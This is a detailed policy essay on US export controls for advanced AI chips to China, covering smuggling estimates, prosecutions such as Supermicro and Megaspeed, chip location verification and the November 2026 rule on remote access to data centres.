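The Diffusion Rule had not moved the part covering lower-tier chips. If the non-enforcement policy covered everything the rule had moved, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought Nvidia's fastest chips without a licence while still needing one for some slower chips. Nobody would have designed this deliberately, which supports BIS's view that it never meant to drop the requirement.

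An anonymous memo of 29 May, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", alerted Washington to the problem, and BIS published its guidance on Sunday 31 May. A BIS official said that the gap had never existed and that anyone who had shipped chips to these companies without a licence had broken the law. Other Trump officials thought such shipments had been legal until the guidance came out (Hawkins, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*). According to the memo, BIS had also told a company in writing that it needed no licence. The official denied that BIS had issued such an opinion, but said it was still checking its records for other written communications.

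BIS has the better argument about the text of the rules, because the licence requirement stayed in the regulations. But a company could reasonably have read BIS's 2025 announcement as saying that companies would not be punished, which would make a penalty for past sales hard to justify. The guidance also let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing chips they already had.

It is unclear whether Chinese companies used the gap. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) cites one anonymous industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese subsidiaries, but it gives no supporting records. That number would at least match the Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought it very likely that Chinese companies had bought the chips on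 a large scale.

Nvidia said it could not have made such sales because BIS had sent it a letter requiring a licence. But most of its chips reach customers in servers built by other companies, which the letter did not bind. Nvidia said its partners had behaved as though there were no gap, and some companies did apply for licences to supply Alibaba in Malaysia.

The memo described a second possible gap, in the rule requiring foundries to check who their customers are. Saif Khan, who worked on that rule in the Biden administration, argued that it depended on the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing. If so, TSMC could have made advanced AI chips for a Chinese company such as Tencent without checking for a Huawei connection. BIS also denied that this gap existed, but the May guidance did not address it. In November 2026 BIS tightened the foundry rule and, according to Morrison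 Foerster, applied the same headquarters and ultimate-parent test to companies that rent chips.

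## Chip smuggling and the means of enforcement, 2023–2026

A supplier can check who owns its customer and still lose track of its chips if the customer lies about where they are going. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled AI chips into China that year. Within three years, estimates had risen to hundreds of thousands.

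### How many chips reached China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The evidence came from six news outlets and three Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls those figures patchy and probably unreliable.

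CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy servers directly from the manufacturers and send some of them to China. CNAS then simulated many random combinations of plausible values for the number of such companies and the size of their orders. The weakest input is the number of undetected front companies, which CNAS extrapolated from a few reported cases. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

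Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses H100-equivalents because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power at the time, and three times what China got from legal H20 imports before April 2025. At the low end of the range, smuggling would still have supplied about a fifth of China's computing power. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

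Epoch AI combined two calculations. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips leaving lawful supply chains, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discounted these allegations for exaggeration, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. They considered rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible (a note gives 60 as the upper limit). The assumed detection rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, since a rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent from the same cases.

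The other calculation starts from the sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 by about 200 to 12,000 chips each, then added an allowance for chips obtained without a vendor. This gave a median of 700,000 for both years together, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates use some of the same news reports and probably count some of the same chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he built on CNAS's figure for 2024, so his result is not independent either.

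Smuggling was very likely large enough to matter by 2025. It is much less certain whether smuggled chips supplied a fifth of China's AI computing power or half.

### The prosecutions

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of reported diversions. Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore. American prosecutors have charged people over the Supermicro servers, but the evidence on Megaspeed comes mostly from journalists.

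These are the main American cases:

| Case | Goods | Route | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | False shipping papers, to China and Hong Kong | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Charges, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s that allegedly arrived | Malaysia and Thailand | Indictment, November 2025 |
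| Supermicro employees, New York | $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China | A company in Southeast Asia, then brokers | Indictment, March 2026 |

Hao Global's plea is the strongest evidence in the table, because the company and its owner admitted the conduct. About 1,776 of its chips are believed to have reached China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand.

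The Supermicro indictment describes a scheme on a different scale. According to prosecutors, the Southeast Asian buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself in that indictment.

On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced the Hao Global case and President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Trump's announcement makes it harder for prosecutors to tell a jury that the chip was too dangerous for China to have. It does not excuse the smuggling, because the H200 needed a licence both before and after.

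Singapore has brought its own cases under its fraud laws. In February 2025 it charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in transactions worth $390 million. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies in all.

### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's inspections found equipment containing about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's entry on the company is based on the missing 50,000, but those chips have not necessarily gone to China. New servers can sit in boxes for months before anyone installs them. Chinese companies could also rent chips in Southeast Asia, often lawfully, so Megaspeed could have served them without sending any chips to China.

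Reuters later saw internal records of 110 contracts and other transactions from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, reports that the largest included deposits from a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records do not show hardware reaching China or identify the final users. The total overstates the size of the business because it counts loans, deposits and amendments to the same agreements.

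American and Singaporean officials had long been investigating by then. The Commerce Department opened its case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list of companies it would not sell to.

Megaspeed may have kept buying Nvidia's systems despite Nvidia's refusal to sell to it. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists a July 2025 order with Aivres for $804 million worth of Nvidia's newest systems. Aivres is a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Reuters could not establish whether Aivres delivered the systems or had any licence it needed. If Aivres did deliver them, Nvidia's refusal achieved little, because other companies could still sell servers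 containing Nvidia's chips.

Singapore's police had begun their own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on the way to Malaysia. BIS agents visited Megaspeed on 24 June, with the company's consent. The police interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, that day and took her passport. The police needed records from other countries to find out where the servers had gone. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI brought little help.

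In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked enough evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. She left the same day. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

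The Justice Department had meanwhile taken the lead in the American investigation from Commerce. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter. Kessler told them to follow the rules in handling the case, but some officials thought the contact could taint it, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays this account from the New York Times. In their joint statement of November 2026, the departments said only that the Justice Department took the lead after the June visit.

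On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, five related companies and the Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List, 17 months after its agents visited. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Alibaba disputes its subsidiary's listing. BIS needs much less evidence to list a company than a prosecutor needs to convict one, so the difficulty of proof alone does not easily explain the delay.

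### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

The affair reached Nvidia's own management in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom American officials suspected of working with Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not confirm that suspicion, and China called the accusations groundless. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

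Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, after President Trump urged it to. Attorney General Todd Blanche had told Trump that he had no evidence that Huang posed a national security risk. But The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), from Reuters, says that the department never formally investigated Huang. Blanche relied on its inquiries into Supermicro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was a cooperating witness and not a target.

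Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted anything. Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia's staff from looking in some of the boxes, and that Teter had then cut off sales. He also denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy.

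Three days later Blanche said on television that the department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang. He added that investigations involving Nvidia continued because of the companies it dealt with (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). The chairman of the House committee on China called Huang's testimony "not credible". Blanche's statement deserves some weight because investigators had Nvidia's documents and had interviewed its staff. But it does not fully exonerate Nvidia, because nobody had opened a criminal inquiry into the company's conduct.

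Congress is also scrutinising the officials. House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records of Nvidia's contacts with the investigators. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Checks, inspections and fines

BIS handles roughly 40,000 licence applications a year for all goods, but smugglers either don't apply or lie about the buyer. Sellers therefore have to look for warning signs, such as a new company with no website ordering thousands of chips. But a supplier may see only the first buyer, and Jensen Huang told senators that the smuggled chips had gone astray with "our customers' customers' customer".

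Some suppliers also inspect the equipment after delivery. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, but the chips still reportedly went to a customer in China. An inspector can't confirm that servers will stay in a building after the visit.

BIS makes more than 1,000 inspections abroad each year and needs the host government's permission for them. Since October 2022 it has been able to pressure governments that refuse. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of buyers it cannot verify, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. American authorities have also reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers.

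BIS has a small staff and budget for this work. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The United States exports about $2 trillion of goods a year. BIS's budget in 2025 was $191 million, while Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware were worth 24 times as much. The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided about $235 million. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

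The penalties look severe by comparison, but they may not deter a smuggler who expects to escape them. Smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million worth could resell them for $150 million to $200 million. The maximum civil fine, at twice the purchase price, would be $200 million. If the smuggler had a one in four chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $50 million, which would cancel all the gross profit at the lower resale price but only half of it at the higher one. The real chance of paying is probably lower, because investigators can detect a scheme but be unable to punish the people behind it. Selling the chips inside China is not illegal there, and a shell company can disappear before BIS fines it. The threat of prison matters more to people who live in the United States or travel there.

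More money would let BIS inspect more buildings, but BIS would still not know where most chips were. CNAS therefore proposed requiring exporters and owners to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the country or changes owner. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, paid from the fines. Rewards suit this trade well because moving thousands of servers involves warehouse workers, freight agents and accountants who may know that the paperwork is false.

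### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could also report its location. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because the signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. A better method relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result, and the server measures how long this took. The chip cannot prepare its answer in advance because it does not know the number. If the round trip takes $t$ seconds and light travels at $c$, about 300,000 kilometres per second, the distance $d$ between the server and the chip satisfies

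$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A reply within 1 millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a round trip to a chip 150 kilometres away takes at least 1.5 milliseconds over fibre, and usually longer because cables bend and network equipment adds delays. The method therefore places the chip somewhere within a circle around the server, often hundreds of kilometres wide, and cannot identify the building.

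That is often precise enough. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a message from Singapore needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A chip in nearby Johor, in Malaysia, should easily meet that limit. It is much harder to tell a chip in Hanoi from one just across the Chinese border, because the border is only about 140 kilometres away and the response times would differ by less than a millisecond.

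A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, and forwarding the question through a computer near the server does not help, because only the chip has the key. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is in China, since the network may be busy. Somebody who extracted the key from the hardware could also answer from anywhere. The test works only on chips that are switched on and connected. It would have located any of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips that were running in Malaysia, but it could not have distinguished those still in boxes from those in a Chinese data centre with no outside connection. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it over the network.

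Nvidia has objected most strongly to remote control of its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden "kill switch" or backdoor would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained such features, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia therefore has reason to worry about sales, since foreign buyers may prefer chips that no American company can monitor. Reber's security argument is much weaker against a timing test, which only requires the chip to sign a number and does not let anyone turn the chip off.

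Nvidia undermined its own objection in December 2025, when it disclosed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install the software, so it can help a cloud company keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler will leave it out.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require controlled chips to have location verification before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that somebody had tampered with it. The requirement would mostly not apply to older chips already abroad, although software updates could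 cover some of them.

The bill had support from both parties but was still before Congress in early December 2026. BIS may not need to wait for it, because it can already attach conditions to licences. CNAS suggested using that power to require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. BIS could then deny new chips to an owner that failed to provide this proof, without having to prove where the old ones went.

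## Renting chips from abroad: the remote access rule of November 2026

A company in Shanghai can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia by sending in data and getting results back, without the chips leaving the country. Until November 2026 such rentals were usually legal, because the EAR cover goods, software and technology, and computing time is none of these. BIS took this position in an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

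BIS did not change that position when it restricted AI chips in October 2022. A Chinese developer then needed a licence to buy H100s, and BIS would normally refuse it, but the developer could rent 10,000 of them from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully. From November 2023, a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary also needed a licence to buy the chips, but it could still rent them.

### What Chinese companies rented

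Nobody has published a full count of these rentals. One of the better documented cases involved INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 in all, for roughly $100 million, and that INF Tech would use them in Jakarta. The seller was Aivres, the server maker that also appears in Megaspeed's records.

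The practice was common. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that Chinese laboratories use Blackwell chips and that Nvidia knows it. Some cloud companies seem to have depended on these customers. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

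A customer who rented chips abroad instead of buying smuggled ones avoided the smugglers' mark-up, could get the newest chips with the manufacturer's support, and broke no law. A developer that only wants the trained weights gains little from owning the chips, since it can send the weights home in minutes.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not, for example, a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. The H200 policy of January 2026 required customer checks, but only by buyers of those chips.

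Congress tried a more direct approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of an item as it controls the item's export. The House passed a version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but the Senate passed neither.

By August 2026 the administration was reportedly drafting its own rule (Tom's Hardware, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*). BIS released the rule on 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. The agency relied on the 2018 export control act to skip the usual advance notice and public comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

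The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

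### When a data centre needs a licence

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also applies to data centres in allied countries, so it covers exports to a Norwegian company that wants to rent thousands of chips to Tencent. BIS reviews applications case by case.

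The rule also applies if the use changes after delivery. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s for local banks, loses those customers and offers Alibaba remote access to the chips. Under the EAR, a new end use within the same country can count as a transfer, so the Thai company needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export.

The rule has no de minimis level, so a controlled American chip stays under it after a manufacturer builds the chip into a foreign machine, however much the machine's foreign parts are worth. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

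The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media service displays, because the Bureau of Industry and Security believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, some disruption. It is hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and an operator who rents out whole servers may not see which job is running.

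Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Qualifying shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). BIS still regulates the movement and use of the chips, so that summary is not quite right to describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. The new licence requirement does not cover rentals below the threshold.

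That legal design leaves a gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. Renting a chip could therefore require a licence if it is in Johor but not if it is in Virginia, although American officials would find the Virginia data centre much easier to inspect or shut down.

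### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758\ \text{H100s}$$

It takes far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips to reach the limit. These figures use the company's published speeds:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,824 | 758 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 |
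| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 2.88 million | 4.2 |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 4.32 million | 2.8 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 chips | 10 million | 1.2 |

The Vera Rubin figure is based on the training speed Nvidia announced in January 2026. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

A customer just below the limit can still do serious work. If 758 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the same run would take

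$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.6 \times 10^{22}} \approx 127\ \text{days}$$

At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost about $4.6 million. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the old control on weights, would take more than ten years. The limit therefore blocks the largest training runs but still allows developers to train a model that was among the world's best open models in December 2024. Better training methods will let developers do more within the same limit.

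TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit, though it gets more than three times as much computing as one that rents 10,000 for a week. A limit on total operations would match the danger better, but operators would have to meter every customer, and exporters would have to predict the total before shipping.

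### Disputes over "linked" and "significant"

The rule counts linked data centres together, because an operator could otherwise avoid a per-building limit by spreading its Chinese customers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator provides Chinese customers with 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta, each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

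Large cloud companies normally connect their sites so that one can take over if another fails, and it is unclear how much connection makes them a "unified whole". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the equipment that Chinese customers use from the rest, and to comment before 19 January 2027 on the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

Separating the chips would limit training more than everyday use of a finished model. For training, ten unconnected groups of 700 H100s are a poor substitute for 7,000 in one place. But each group can run its own copy of a finished model for its own users. A Chinese company could run a popular chatbot from many small sites this way, provided the sites really are separate.

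The threshold for "significant" is 12 million, but its effect depends on whose use counts towards it. Morrison Foerster refer to computing supplied to "companies", while Wiley refer to "an entity". If all Chinese customers count together, three unrelated start-ups with 300 H100s each put a data centre over the limit. If each counts separately, the same data centre could serve dozens of them without a licence. Counting them together fits BIS's aim better, because otherwise a developer could avoid the limit by dividing its order among subsidiaries.

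### What an operator must know about its customers

The licence requirement depends on knowledge, which under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge when someone deliberately ignores the facts. Data centres, foundries and chip exporters now have to investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

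It is difficult for an operator to know who uses its chips if it rents them to a reseller. A Malaysian data centre might lease 1,000 H100s to a firm in Singapore that serves 40 start-ups, most with parent companies in China. The rule covers indirect access, but the Malaysian company may have no contract with the start-ups and no right to know who they are. It could demand that information from the reseller, but the reseller could give false answers.

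A company can also move its headquarters more easily than its factories. A start-up founded in Hangzhou might open a head office in Singapore, put its shares in a Cayman Islands company and leave most of its engineers in China. On paper, its parent and headquarters would then both be outside the D:5 countries. BIS demands that operators look into control as well as ownership, which suggests that it would not always accept such an arrangement, but an honest operator has no simple test to apply.

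The chip seller is even further removed from whoever rents the chips, and the data centre it supplies may not have any customers yet. The seller has to rely on a written promise from the data centre and on whatever it notices later. A crude rule such as Nvidia's 51 percent is therefore appealing, because a supplier can check it from a customer's accounts. But the rule does not match the legal test. A large operator could earn only 10 percent of its revenue from China and still exceed 12 million TPP.

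### Were earlier rentals legal?

The law firm Morrison Foerster says that, in the rule, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of past data centre projects with Chinese users. Billions of dollars in fines could depend on whether those assertions are correct.

In the rule, BIS describes the older licence requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips because one Chinese tenant had already agreed to use all of them, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant from the start. That purchase looks quite different from one made for a general cloud service that later attracts a Chinese customer.

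The operators have the stronger argument for most ordinary rentals. BIS had told the industry twice that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR. Many in Congress also believed that stopping it required a new law, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. And the 90-day period would be odd if existing services were already illegal, because BIS would be giving companies three months to keep breaking the law.

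BIS's power over chips already in place is also uncertain. If a data centre keeps the same Chinese customers and moves no hardware, it is hard to say what it has exported or transferred since November. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it gives less reason to comply to one content to keep running its existing machines.

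### Five countries under suspicion

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. It also restores earlier licence requirements for several other country groups, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) describes this discretion as wide.

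The trade figures give some reason to suspect Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of Taiwanese servers China reports importing is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its next destination, so the gap mainly shows that servers travel through other countries. Many of them could be ordinary machines that need no licence.

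Prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs. SemiAnalysis concludes from these figures and private data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. This is within Epoch AI's wide range for smuggling, though the two estimates cover different periods and outsiders cannot check the private data.

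Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company doing the same needs one. The exemption doesn't cover the remote access control, so Microsoft would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP from that data centre to Chinese companies.

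The new system may feel to the Malaysian company much like the Diffusion Rule it formally replaced. BIS has dropped the national caps, but the company again has to ask Washington for permission to buy, while its American competitor does not. This gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage whether or not they are more careful about their customers.

BIS also gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced processor is a data-centre chip. The change affects designers without approved or authorised status if they or their ultimate parents are in places where AI chips can't be sent without a licence. Without this change, a company that could no longer buy or rent Nvidia's chips might have ordered chips of its own design from TSMC through a Singapore office.

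BIS threatens governments as well as companies. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the export control system, or action against the companies involved. Import restrictions would mean using America's security controls on imports to enforce its controls on exports. If a government failed to watch its data centres, the US could impose tariffs or quotas on that country's electronics exports, possibly under Section 232.

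Some of these governments had already acted. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required companies to notify it before they export or transship American AI chips, and Singapore has prosecuted people for lying to server suppliers. Neither measure restricts renting out chips that stay in the country. To satisfy the US government fully, Malaysia would have to supervise the customers of the data centres it has worked hard to attract.

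### Cancelled orders and a divided industry

Companies reacted before most licence decisions could have been made. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

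SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That sum would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years at $2 per chip-hour. It roughly indicates how large the business had become, although some customers may not have been Chinese and some delayed projects may go ahead with a licence.

SemiAnalysis argued against closing off remote access a few days before BIS did so. Patel and colleagues prefer that Chinese laboratories use American chips abroad because the profits go to American companies and the United States can monitor the work and cut off access almost instantly. They add that Chinese developers publish research and open models that American start-ups use, and that renting makes China slightly less eager to adopt its own chips. They would rather restrict chipmaking equipment, as the MATCH Act would.

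Renting chips to Chinese customers has an advantage over selling them, because Washington can cut off access and stop future training runs, but the weights from earlier runs will already be in China. Monitoring is also limited, because a foreign operator may not see what its customers train and, before the rule, seldom had to tell BIS who they were. A licence could require operators to identify their customers. Because BIS chose case-by-case review, it can still allow supervised rentals, which would keep some of the benefits Patel and colleagues describe.

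Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and renting chips abroad only to run their models, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The threshold encourages this, since small unconnected sites can serve users. Training at home would increase demand for Huawei's chips and for smuggled ones, at least until Chinese factories could make enough chips.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The licensed sales of H200s to China do not strictly contradict him, because the H200 is no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip.

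The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis and remove the need to identify a hardware transfer behind every rental. Patel and colleagues expected the bill or something similar to advance after Jensen Huang's resignation. The Act would not, by itself, stop a president from bargaining the restriction away. BIS suspended the affiliates rule six weeks after issuing it, and the deadline for existing rentals is still more than two months away.
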